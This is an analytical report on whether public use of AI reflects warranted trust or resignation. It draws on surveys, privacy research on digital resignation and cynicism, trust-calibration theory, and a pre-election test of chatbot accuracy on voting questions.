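# Resignation and Warranted Trust in the Public's Long-Run Acceptance of AI

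## Why using AI does not show trust in it

Public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people either do not resist AI systems or call their use acceptable. Some have warranted trust, meaning they have good evidence that a system does what they rely on it to do. Others want control over the system, or over the data it collects about them, but believe they cannot have it, a state researchers call resignation. Both groups carry on without complaint, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which attitude someone holds.

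The problem arises with three kinds of technology. Surveillance technology records where people go, what they look like or what they do online. Algorithmic scoring turns records about a person into a number or ranking that helps a lender, employer or court make a decision. AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People usually have more choice about assistants than about the other two. Someone who dislikes an assistant can often close it, but a pedestrian cannot switch off a street camera and a loan applicant does not pick the scoring formula. The bank uses the score, and the applicant is only subject to it. For much surveillance and most scoring, then, there are no usage figures for the people being watched or scored, and the only outward sign of their attitude is whether they protest.

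In December 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg. When the company passed one billion active users in July, it said, "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply" (quoted by CTV News). That may be true of many users, but a count of users cannot show that confidence is the reason. In the same year, the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, according to Gallup (2026).

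### Four users of one assistant

Suppose four people use the same AI assistant every day. An accountant has checked its answers against her own books for months and found them accurate. A student believes it because it sounds confident. A claims clerk dislikes it, but her employer requires her to use it. A retired man taps the button because it appeared on his phone one morning, and he has never thought about whether to trust it. Usage figures would count all four as daily users without showing which of them trust the assistant.

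All four cases are plausible. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which summarises a survey of 5,154 people in July 2026, reports that 31% of employed US adults say their job requires AI. As for the retired man, 10% of US adults were not sure whether they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The student's behaviour is also common. More than a quarter of US adults had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the week before a May 2026 poll, according to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

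Tone partly explains the student's case. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, found that a moderately confident tone moved people toward the assistant's view, while flat, definitive statements could make them less willing to change their minds. So an assistant gains influence by sounding sure, up to a point, and a wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one.

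The four differ in how they would react to a change, especially if the assistant's answers got worse or a real alternative appeared. A real alternative is one that the person is free to choose without too much expense or trouble.

| | The answers get worse | A real alternative appears |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Her checks catch it, and she relies on the assistant less | She tests the newcomer and switches if it does better |
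| Student | He carries on for as long as it sounds sure | He switches if the newcomer sounds more convincing |
| Claims clerk | She carries on, because the requirement stands | She leaves |
| Retired man | He carries on and probably does not notice | He stays with whatever his phone offers |

People whose trust is warranted should use a system more when it improves and less when it gets worse, as in the accountant's row of the table. Resigned people should behave more like the clerk. They keep using a system that gets worse, because their use never depended on its quality, and they leave when a real alternative appears, even if the old system works well. The clerk is resigned only if she also thinks she cannot change the requirement to use the tool. A colleague who dislikes the tool just as much but is fighting the requirement through the union is not resigned. Three of the four people in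 the table keep using a product after it deteriorates, for three unrelated reasons, so continued use of a worsening system rules out warranted trust but does not establish resignation.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this in the laboratory. Participants answered 30 questions with definite right answers, on subjects such as physics and probability. Then they discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered those again. The researchers instructed the assistant to always argue for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded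 them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

Participants therefore behaved like the accountant when they were given an answer key, and otherwise like the student. The questions were hard (students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, with two options to choose from), so people had little chance of catching a mistake unaided. This makes the experiment a fair model of asking an assistant about tax law or a rash, but a poorer model of asking about one's own trade. Five conversations in one sitting also cannot show what people learn over years. The results are still relevant to the long run because participants relied heavily on the assistant before it had earned their confidence, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of error.

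### Use, acceptance, approval and trust

Surveys and news reports often treat use, acceptance, approval and trust as the same thing, but each can occur without the others. Use means operating a system, whatever one thinks of it. Acceptance, as above, is the absence of resistance, or a statement that the system's use is acceptable. Approval is the view that a system or practice is good. Trust is the expectation that a system will reliably do what one relies on it to do. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, makes the related point that what people think about a thing differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

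Many people use AI without trusting it much. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of US adults had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Even if everyone in that 21% had used AI for research, about 30% of adults would have done so without that much trust in it. This need not be a contradiction, although Quinnipiac's own commentator called it one. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers survey, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." In the Quinnipiac poll, another 49% said they can trust AI "only some of the time", and someone who checks what she reads could correctly give that answer.

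Using AI does not mean approving of it either. Adults under 30 stand out in the Pew survey for how much they use AI, but Gottfried and colleagues found them more likely than older people to expect it to harm both society and them personally.

People can use a system at work without accepting it. Fortune (2026) described a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools at some point in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Another 33% had not used AI at all. Because the survey listed these non-users separately, those who bypassed the tools presumably use them on other days, and a company that counts active accounts would count them as adopters. Some may just have found the tools slow, while others were quietly resisting them.

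People can accept AI without approving of it. *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview and diary study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, describes a few participants who remembered concluding early on that these systems "weren't going away" and deciding to use them more so as not to fall behind. Believing that AI is inevitable does not mean believing it is good. These participants did later come to trust the assistants, so people's initial attitudes may not last.

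People often accept AI without trusting it when it is used in decisions about people. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring if it did not make the final decision. Fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised, whether in hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. People who let a program sort applications but insist that a human choose among them accept the program without trusting it to decide.

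In medicine, approval of AI differs from trust in it. A Quinnipiac poll found that 43% of adults expect AI to do more good than harm in health care. When asked to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted both the tool and a person. The pollsters read this as distrust, but respondents might also have reasonably thought that two readers miss different things. People can also trust AI that they oppose. For example, a person may trust a face-recognition camera to identify her correctly and oppose it for exactly that reason.

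### Two kinds of evidence on change

Survey researchers have two main ways to measure change, such as whether people are growing more trusting or more resigned. Lipps (2021) defines both in *Panel Surveys*: in a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample of people the same questions each time, while in a panel they return to the same people.

The choice matters because opposite movements cancel out in a total. Suppose 50 out of 100 people trust a system this year, and by next year 20 of them have lost their trust while 20 of the others have gained it. The total is still 50, although 40 people have changed their minds. Lipps gives the example of unemployment, where the rate can look stable for years while individuals move in and out of work more often than one would guess from it. Statisticians call the change in the total "net change" and the number of people who moved "gross change".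 Datta, O’Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, explain that a panel can measure both, while a repeated cross-section can measure only net change.

An AI assistant in a government office provides a real case. In 2025 the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave some of its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook and similar programs, for an eight-week trial. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, compared the answers of 124 employees before and after. Average trust, on a five-point scale, went from 3.20 to 3.24. The researchers also sorted employees into three groups according to how useful, easy and trustworthy they found the tool and how much they meant to use it:

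| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 35 | 31 |
| Cautiously Positive | 70 | 78 |
| Champions | 19 | 15 |

The group totals barely moved, but 44 of the 124 employees had changed group, 23 toward a more favourable view and 21 toward a less favourable one. A new sample in week eight would have missed nearly all of these changes.

Some of the movement is probably noise. People who score unusually high or low on one day tend to score nearer the middle on another, even if their views have not changed, and 25 of the 44 moves ended in the middle group. A national panel has the same problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of US adults, one from late winter and one from summer, and 1,241 people answered both. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, well within the margin of error. The correlation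 between each person's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean the answers lined up perfectly. Both real changes of mind and careless answering lower the correlation, and two surveys are not enough to separate them.

A repeated cross-sectional survey can sometimes reveal opposite shifts that cancel out in the overall figure, provided it records the groups that are shifting. Overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between the Rutgers surveys of late 2024 and summer 2026, while it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The researchers could see this reversal because they had asked about party. No standard question separates people who trust a system from those who have given up objecting to it, so a swap between these two groups could go unnoticed.

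Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, also help separate cause from effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to be good for the country, against 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may make people more optimistic about it, or people who were already optimistic may use it more. Lipps illustrates the problem with invented figures in which unemployed people score two points lower on wellbeing than employed people. In this example, panel data show that those who lost their jobs were already one point lower beforehand, so unemployment accounts for only half of the gap.

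There is still little such evidence for AI. In April 2025, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes in the United States, and of only a few partial ones in Germany and the United Kingdom. The Annenberg panel has begun to fill the gap, with two rounds about four months apart. But panel members drop out, and Lipps notes that those whose lives are changing drop out more than the rest, so a panel can undercount the change it is meant to record.

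## What digital resignation is and what it is not

This report defines resignation as wanting control but believing it out of reach. The definition follows *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), in which the American communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for this state in relation to the information that digital organisations hold about people.

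Digital resignation requires both a wish to limit data collection and a belief that one can't. Suppose a supermarket uses a loyalty card to record everything a shopper buys. If she wants to limit the record but thinks she can't, she is resigned. If she wants to limit it and thinks she can, she is not resigned, even if she puts off doing so. If she doesn't mind the record, she is indifferent, whether or not she could stop it.

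The definition does not specify what the shopper does, whether she trusts the supermarket, or whether she is right that she lacks control. A resigned shopper may still pay cash out of stubbornness, think the supermarket completely honest, or be mistaken about her options.

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) extends the idea from personal data to AI itself, drawing on workshops with German pupils aged 15 to 18. It uses "AI resignation" to mean a sense of having little power over a future that AI seems to have settled already. This feeling is broader than resignation about personal data and harder to define. We know what it would mean for a pupil to control her own data, but no single person controls the course of AI, so she can want at most some say in it.

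### How company practices could lead to resignation

Draper and Turow's theory responds to the "privacy paradox", in which people tell researchers that they worry about privacy but hand over their data anyway. According to a Policy & Internet article on Draper's work, advertisers and retailers have cited the paradox as an argument against regulation. In their view, informed customers weigh the exchange and accept it.

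Draper and Turow explain the same behaviour differently. People want some control over what companies know about them, but they come to believe that they cannot have it, so it is sensible not to try. This is why Draper and Turow call resignation a rational response to consumer surveillance. They also argue that routine business practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. Companies benefit because customers who have given up keep supplying data.

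*Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) picks out three such practices from the theory: complicated policies, offers of superficial control, and "seductive surveillance", or playing up the conveniences that come with monitoring.

Complicated policies make it hard for people to control their data. *Privy* (2026), which presents a tool that helps people use their legal privacy rights, found that the main obstacle was working out the steps needed to use a right on a particular service. It suggests that people disengage when they have to piece together policies, nested settings menus and accounts that span several brands. The name "privacy policy" can also mislead people. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than half of US adults know that such a policy is not a promise to keep their data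 from other companies. People who take the name for a promise wrongly trust the company, so they are not resigned.

Superficial control gives people a choice that changes little. Cookie banners, for example, often have a large, bright button for accepting and a fainter one for managing preferences, a design that a columnist for The Irish Times (2025) called "a choreography of resignation". Someone who refuses meets the same question on the next site, and may well conclude that refusing is pointless. Siebold and colleagues describe a similar pattern among pupils who set screen-time limits on their phones, switched them off again and spent even longer online. The pupils mostly blamed their own lack of self-control and seldom mentioned the design of the apps. Each failed attempt gave them another reason to think that trying was useless.

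Seductive surveillance works differently, because it affects whether people want control more than whether they believe control is possible. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 people who regularly drive cars with driver-assistance systems, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The drivers often justified the camera that watches them inside the cabin with the reason for the road-facing cameras, that the car has to see to drive safely. If this kind of persuasion succeeds completely, customers are contented rather than resigned.

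### Whether companies cultivate resignation or only benefit from it

The word "cultivation" in Draper and Turow's title could mean that companies cause resignation or, more strongly, that they do so intentionally. It is hard to dispute that companies benefit from resignation, but this proves little by itself, since they could benefit without causing it.

People have other reasons to feel helpless. For *Privacy Cynicism*, Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) held twelve focus groups with 96 internet users in Berlin and Frankfurt in September 2014, a little over a year after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. One participant traced the feeling of lost control to a news report that hackers had broken into PayPal, a story PayPal had nothing to gain from. Another pointed out that junk mail arrived long before the internet did. Resignation also doesn't require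 a company at all. The Nordic Centre for Internet and Society's *Special theme in Big Data & Society on Digital Resignation* includes work on resignation toward the welfare state and on privacy cynicism under compulsory location disclosure on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

The best evidence here that company practices help cause resignation comes from the *Privy* user study. Participants who had struggled alone to exercise their privacy rights often completed the same tasks once they had targeted help, so the difficulty of the process, and not just their attitude, had held them back. But completing a task does not show that they felt in control. A direct test would give one group banners and settings that make refusal easy, give another group the usual kind, and ask both some months later how much control they think they have. Draper and Turow's theoretical framework for studying resignation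 can motivate such an experiment but not replace it.

Intention is even harder to show. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looks for contradictions inside privacy policies, draws a comparison with greenwashing, where companies overstate how well they treat the environment. It cites Bowen (2014), who showed that greenwashing often arises from the complexity of organisations rather than from calculated deception. Resignation could arise in the same way. Lawyers might write a long policy to protect the company in court, and designers might enlarge the accept button because more visitors then click it, without anyone intending to make customers feel resigned.

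Some companies may act more knowingly. McGuigan and colleagues argue that the advertising industry's "privacy-preserving" redesigns often serve to keep its data-driven business going. Siebold and colleagues write that AI companies "both cultivate and capitalize on" resigned acceptance when they present AI as unstoppable. Their example, from a 2025 book by Karen Hao, is that OpenAI executives answered calls for regulation by saying that competitors would overtake anyone who slowed down. An executive might sincerely believe this, and it might be true. Siebold and colleagues also say that strategies of power are not consciously designed master plans.

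The case that companies benefit from resignation is strong, and the case that they cause it is plausible and partly supported. Whether they intend it varies by company. How to reduce resignation depends on its cause. Simpler ways to refuse should help a good deal if bad design causes most of it, but a better cookie banner will change little if people mainly learn helplessness from breaches, leaks and government surveillance.

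### Neighbouring attitudes

Several research groups have named attitudes close to resignation, often to describe the same survey answers. Lutz and Hoffmann (2023), in *Privacy cynicism*, treat these attitudes as "adjacent but distinct", but the names do not always fit them.

Privacy apathy is the clearest example. Siebold and colleagues summarise the research on it, including a 2016 article by Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick, as finding that young adults know the risks but consider protecting their data futile and leaving digital services unrealistic. These people are resigned rather than apathetic in the everyday sense. Hargittai and Marwick's title quotes a participant asking "What can I really do?", which an indifferent person would not ask.

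Privacy cynicism adds mistrust to resignation. Hoffmann and colleagues define it as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust toward the way online services handle personal data, which makes protection seem futile. They see it as a way to cope with the contradiction of using a service despite worrying about it. A user can ease that contradiction by deciding that any harm would be the fault of forces beyond her control. Trust also lets people take risks, but a trusting user expects the company to treat her well, while a cynical user expects it to treat her badly and uses the service anyway. By the time of *Data Capitalism and the User* (2020), the definition of privacy cynicism included resignation as a component, so the two concepts now overlap.

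Privacy fatigue, which Choi, Park and Jung described in 2018, is weariness with protecting one's data. A tired person might manage her settings if there were fewer of them. Surveillance realism, a term Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable introduced in 2017 in work on reactions to the Snowden leaks, describes people who are uneasy about surveillance but cannot picture a society without it. Surveillance realism concerns how society could be arranged, whereas Draper and Turow's definition of digital resignation concerns a person's own data.

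The last two states in the table below each lack one part of the definition entirely. An indifferent person does not want control over her data. A person who makes a willing trade thinks she could keep her data but prefers the discount or service. Economists and privacy researchers call this weighing of benefits against risks the "privacy calculus". To tell a trade from resignation, a researcher has to ask whether the person believed she could refuse. Turow and colleagues found that even among people who would give a supermarket personal information for discounts, resignation was more common than belief in such trade-offs.

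| Attitude | Wants control? | Thinks control is possible? | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital resignation | Yes | No | Requires no opinion of the company |
| Privacy apathy | Often, despite the name | No | Young adults who know the risks |
| Privacy cynicism | Usually | No | Mistrust, which helps people carry on |
| Privacy fatigue | Yes, or once did | Perhaps, with too much effort | Weariness |
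| Surveillance realism | Uneasy about surveillance | Cannot picture it | Concerns society as a whole |
| Indifference | No | Either | No wish to frustrate |
| Willing trade | Prefers the benefit | Yes | The person could refuse |

Researchers do not always keep to these boundaries. Of Perry and Ammari's 16 drivers, 14 expressed trust in the manufacturers, and one called Tesla's protection of its customers' information "pretty ironclad". Only three voiced specific worries about privacy in their cars. One of the others said he had not really worried about it, adding, "Maybe I should be but I'm not." Perry and Ammari connect these attitudes to digital resignation, which they think companies have cultivated. Most of the drivers do not meet the two-part definition, because they expressed no frustrated wish for control. The five who believed that outsiders already had access to their data, and accepted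 this as inevitable, come closer to meeting it.

Perry and Ammari could reply that years of using smartphones and smart speakers have led the drivers to stop wanting control. They may be right. But if worry, trust and unconcern all count as signs of resignation, no answer a driver could give would count against the theory.

### When people stop wanting control

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe preferences that people unknowingly adjust to what they think they can get. These are now usually called adapted preferences. Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes, rather than simply giving up on getting them, and thinks this is because of their taste.

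Adapted preferences are a serious problem for Draper and Turow's definition, because a person who stops wanting control no longer counts as resigned. Suppose 70 people out of 100 want control over their data and think it out of reach. Over ten years, companies collect more data, nobody gains new rights, and 25 of the 70 gradually stop wanting control. A survey would then find 45 resigned people, a fall of more than a third, just as it would if 25 people had won real control.

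Asking separately whether people want control and whether they think it is out of reach solves only part of the problem. If people have gained control, or think they have, fewer will say it is out of reach. If they have adapted to not having it, fewer will say they want it. But people can also stop wanting control for good reasons, such as learning that a certain kind of data is harmless, and they would give the same answer as those who have adapted. One way to tell the two groups apart would be to offer real, easy-to-use control. Only those who had adapted should then become more interested in it.

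People seldom face this test in ordinary life. Tesla has a web page where owners can request a copy of their data, but Perry and Ammari report that only California residents could get the driving logs. The one driver in their study who got hers found records of door openings and her speed second by second, and the detail surprised her. Even then she struggled to name a specific harm. She was also a privacy researcher who had been concerned from the start, so her reaction shows little about how a contented owner would react.

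Giving something up because it is out of reach becomes sour grapes only when the person also comes to think less of it. Siebold and colleagues describe a pupil who had always wanted to become an architect but was no longer sure, because AI would probably be able to do the work soon. The pupil may be wrong about architecture and AI, but still remembers the ambition and knows why it faded. If the pupil had decided that architecture was a dull profession anyway, that would be sour grapes in Elster's sense. Someone whose preference has adapted in this way may be unable to report the change, so a single round of interviews or survey questions cannot establish whether it happened. Turow and colleagues worry about the same drift in society at large, where companies taking people's data becomes more normal the more people accept that it will happen.

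Privacy cynicism and adapted preferences can both start when someone uses a service that worries her. In privacy cynicism, she keeps the worry and blames forces beyond her control, so a researcher can still find it by asking. If her preferences adapt, she loses the worry, which is more comfortable for her but much harder for anyone else to detect.

### Resigned users who still take precautions

The word "resignation" suggests people who do nothing. Chiu and Foote (2026) in effect tested this idea by interviewing 15 users of AI companions, which are chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that act as a friend or partner. In the interviews, held in February and March 2025, they asked separately about privacy from the companion and privacy from the company that runs it.

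Many participants trusted the companion but not the company. They told the chatbot about their health, families and relationships, partly because it would not gossip. Many felt uncertain or powerless when it came to the company. One said of the companion that "you're in control of what you're able to say to it", but doubted that users had much control beyond that. Another supposed the company would keep a copy of any chat a user deleted.

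The same people took precautions before they typed anything. Four used false names, one had a separate email address, and others withheld their photographs or surnames. They had given up on controlling what the company did with their words afterwards, so they limited what they gave it. A person can therefore be resigned about what a company does with her data and still be careful about what she discloses, but a survey question about control over "my data" would make her combine the two in one answer.

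Chiu and Foote also argue that some users consciously choose to "not think about" the company, because staying on guard would spoil the closeness they came for. They call this a strategic choice, not passive resignation. The idea is plausible, but the precautions are better evidence against passivity. "Not think about" is Chiu and Foote's own phrase, and the participant they quote as an example of resignation said "I don't really care too much" and thought their data would probably not matter in the long run, which is closer to indifference.

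A user who really sets the worry aside falls between resignation and a willing trade. She accepts a privacy risk for companionship but avoids thinking about it. She has not adapted her preferences either, since the worry remains and can return when the company reports a breach. Quitting is the least passive response, but Chiu and Foote interviewed only active, highly engaged users and note that their sample lacked people who had quit over privacy.

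### Whether a well-informed person should feel resigned

The belief that control is out of reach can be true or false, unlike the wish for control. When Draper and Turow call resignation rational, they could mean that this belief fits the evidence, or only that giving up makes sense for someone who holds it. Giving up can make sense even if the belief does not fit the evidence, just as staying home makes sense for someone who believes the trains are on strike, even if the strike ended yesterday.

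Hoffmann and colleagues expected skilled internet users to be less cynical because they should feel less powerless. Their focus groups only partly confirmed this. Some unskilled users did feel helpless, but some skilled users were resigned because they knew more. One participant who worked with computers said that inexperienced people can live under the illusion that their data are safe, while experienced people know that "it's simply too much effort to encode everything". Turow and colleagues quizzed US adults on how companies handle data, and their figures imply that about three in four were resigned, whether or not they failed the quiz. This gives no support to the idea that resignation is just ignorance, but the quiz tested general knowledge of data practices and laws, and few people did well on it, so it cannot show how real experts would feel.

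The *Privy* study suggests otherwise. If participants who failed alone often succeeded with help, then "I can't do this" was true of them only without help. Such a belief is accurate but doesn't justify giving up permanently, because someone could build the help they need.

People can also draw too strong a conclusion from an accurate belief. One of the German participants reasoned that users like her had already revealed so much that any hacker could harm them, so she did not really care what she posted. Nobody can take back data that has already spread, but that does not mean a new photograph makes no difference. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that cynicism may encourage risky behaviour in this way and leave unskilled users further behind, since people who think protection is useless do not learn to protect themselves. People also have a motive for this mistake, because believing that nothing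 can help may let them keep using a service they like without blaming themselves. Cho Hichang, whose paper is also on the Nordic Centre's list, studies how both rational evaluation and motivated reasoning shape people's feelings of helplessness.

A well-informed person should be resigned about some things and not others. The user of an AI companion has good reason to doubt that she can take back what she has already told it, but little reason to stop choosing what she tells it next. A Tesla owner in New Jersey was right that he could not see his driving logs, while an owner in California who thought the same was wrong, because the two states had different rules.

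That example also shows the limit of judging resignation one person at a time. No driver can secure access to her data by changing her settings, but enough voters can secure it by changing the law. Siebold and colleagues argue that people who comply with AI because they consider it inevitable help to make it so. Each may be right that refusing alone would change nothing, but they would be wrong to think the same of refusing together. Many resigned people seem to see this. Most US adults in the survey by Turow and colleagues were resigned, and most also called it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information. These majorities are so large that they must overlap heavily, so many people who have given up on controlling their own data still want Congress to act.

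## When trust in an AI system is warranted

Trust, like resignation, rests on a belief that may or may not fit the evidence. A person who trusts an AI system believes it will do what she relies on it to do, and she relies on it willingly even though it could fail. Trust therefore requires some risk. Someone who asks a chatbot when voter registration closes, and plans her week around the answer, could lose her vote if the answer is wrong, whereas someone who quizzes it on capital cities she already knows risks nothing. A claims clerk whose employer makes her use an AI tool also runs a risk, but she relies on the tool without trusting it because she does so unwillingly.

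### Why more trust is not the aim

Trust is a person's attitude, while a system is trustworthy if it reliably does what people rely on it to do. Either can exist without the other. In her TEDx talk at the Houses of Parliament, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill says she would not aim for more trust as such. She says the people who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose fund was a fraud, trusted too much. She thinks the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

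By that standard, an advertising campaign that made people trust AI more without changing the AI would do the public no good and might harm it. The advertiser could still profit, since, as Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* notes, misplaced trust can be quite valuable to those in the business of duping others.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill argues that we need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, and that we do not need it when we have proof. Trust can therefore be warranted and still turn out badly, since whether it was warranted depends on the reasons behind it.

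### Trust that trustworthiness causes

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientists Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues define warranted trust in terms of a "contract", meaning any particular thing people expect of a system, written or not. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it will keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and otherwise unwarranted.

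Jacovi and colleagues insist that a claim of trust specify the contract, because a system can keep one contract and break another. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) assessed six leading models on American election questions, looking separately at accuracy, the handling of doubtful claims, the sources cited and the quality of answers in Spanish. A chatbot could do well on accuracy in English and badly in Spanish, so "I trust it about elections" is too vague to be right or wrong.

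The main example is a model with a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who trusts a model because of its looks may well be trusting a good one. But her trust is unwarranted even if the model is good, because it would not change if engineers secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone.

Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, changing how trustworthy it is, and measuring trust again. They might handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust rises or falls with the system's trustworthiness, the more of it was warranted.

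The experiment by Jones and colleagues with reliable and unreliable assistants comes close to this design, although it compared different groups of people and measured which assistant they followed, not how much trust they reported. Participants favoured the reliable assistant only when they could see the correct answers. Seeing the correct answers therefore determined whether trust in the same assistants was warranted, so warranted trust depends on the information users receive as well as on their good sense.

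Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, came to trust models without warrant.

The test is also harder to run outside a laboratory, because no one can make a bank's scoring formula worse for a month to see whether applicants notice. But companies often change their models, and a researcher could run the test by measuring people's trust before and after an update that changes the error rate. A small change in trust would still be hard to interpret, because people may not have used the new version enough to notice a difference.

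### Calibration, and seven chatbots on how to vote

Warrant concerns what causes trust, while calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. The idea of calibration comes from a 2004 article on trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) summarises this line of work, in which matching trust to capability lowers the risk of trusting too much or too little. Jacovi and colleagues add that people who trust a system too much misuse it, and people who trust it too little leave a good tool unused.

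Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put voters' questions to seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, explains that the researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording, to reflect what people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. Claude got one answer in three wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

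Suppose a voter trusts all seven chatbots equally and, in line with the overall figure, expects about 8 wrong answers in every 60. The table compares her expectation with the chatbots' results. The last row is an estimate that assumes all seven answered the same number of questions.

| Service | Wrong answers in 60 | She expects | Her trust is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20 | 8 | Much too high |
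| Copilot | 15 | 8 | Too high |
| ChatGPT | 6 | 8 | Slightly too low |
| The other four, on average | About 4 | 8 | Too low |

Her level of trust is right for the services on average but wrong for each one. Lee and See have a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems, and her trust has none. If she uses Claude, she may miss a registration deadline. One of its answers gave deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the American broadcaster NPR. If she uses one of the better services, she wastes some time double-checking correct answers.

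Whether a voter should act on a chatbot's answer depends on the stakes as well as on how well calibrated her trust is. Across all seven services, 5.9% of the answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. If checking an official website takes five minutes and always catches the mistake, it is worthwhile for anyone who would spend more than about 85 minutes to save her vote, since 5 divided by 0.059 is roughly 85. Most people who intend to vote would probably spend more than that, so even a perfectly calibrated voter should usually look up the deadline. She might reasonably rely on the same chatbot for a recipe, because a mistake there would matter less.

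A system that is often wrong can still be useful to someone who knows where its mistakes fall. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, but whose correct and incorrect answers follow a visible pattern, so a user who knows the pattern can tell when to trust it. The voting test shows little such pattern, as Gardner reports that the choice of service mattered more than the choice of question. Language did make a difference, however. The services refused, failed on or did not answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, against 14% of the same questions in English.

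OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which also covered NPR's own test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the nonprofit's test went through Anthropic's interface for developers. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft and Meta gave general statements, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, did not respond.

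Anthropic's reply is the right kind of objection, since a test is of little use to voters if it runs on a version they never see. The nonprofit's answer addresses much of it, although "comparable" leaves room for some difference. Microsoft's reply could be true without invalidating the October result. If it is true, anyone who had learned the figure of one in four now needs a new one, because calibration goes out of date whenever a company changes its product.

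### Trusting on other people's word

Few people could work out these rates themselves. A voter can look up one deadline, but she would have to ask a chatbot hundreds of questions and check each reply to learn how often it gets deadlines wrong. Dewey Digital analysed 151,872 answers on 63 races. Scoring and surveillance systems are even harder for the public to check, because loan applicants usually cannot see the formula and pedestrians cannot test the camera.

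Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two routes to warranted trust, and compare both to trust in a doctor. A patient may trust a doctor because his reasoning looks sound, for example if he cites respectable studies, or because he has a good record or graduated from a school with strict exams. The first route requires her to have some idea of what good reasoning looks like. A layperson facing a model built for a specialist's task has no such idea, so she gains nothing from seeing how the model works, even if it is simple. Most people therefore depend on the second route, and in practice they trust the test that the system passed.

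Second-hand trust of this sort is warranted when people who rely on a system would find out if it were bad. This requires a test that a bad system would fail, a tester who is willing and free to report the failure, and a report that reaches the public. If any of these is missing, people get the same reassurance whether the system is good or bad.

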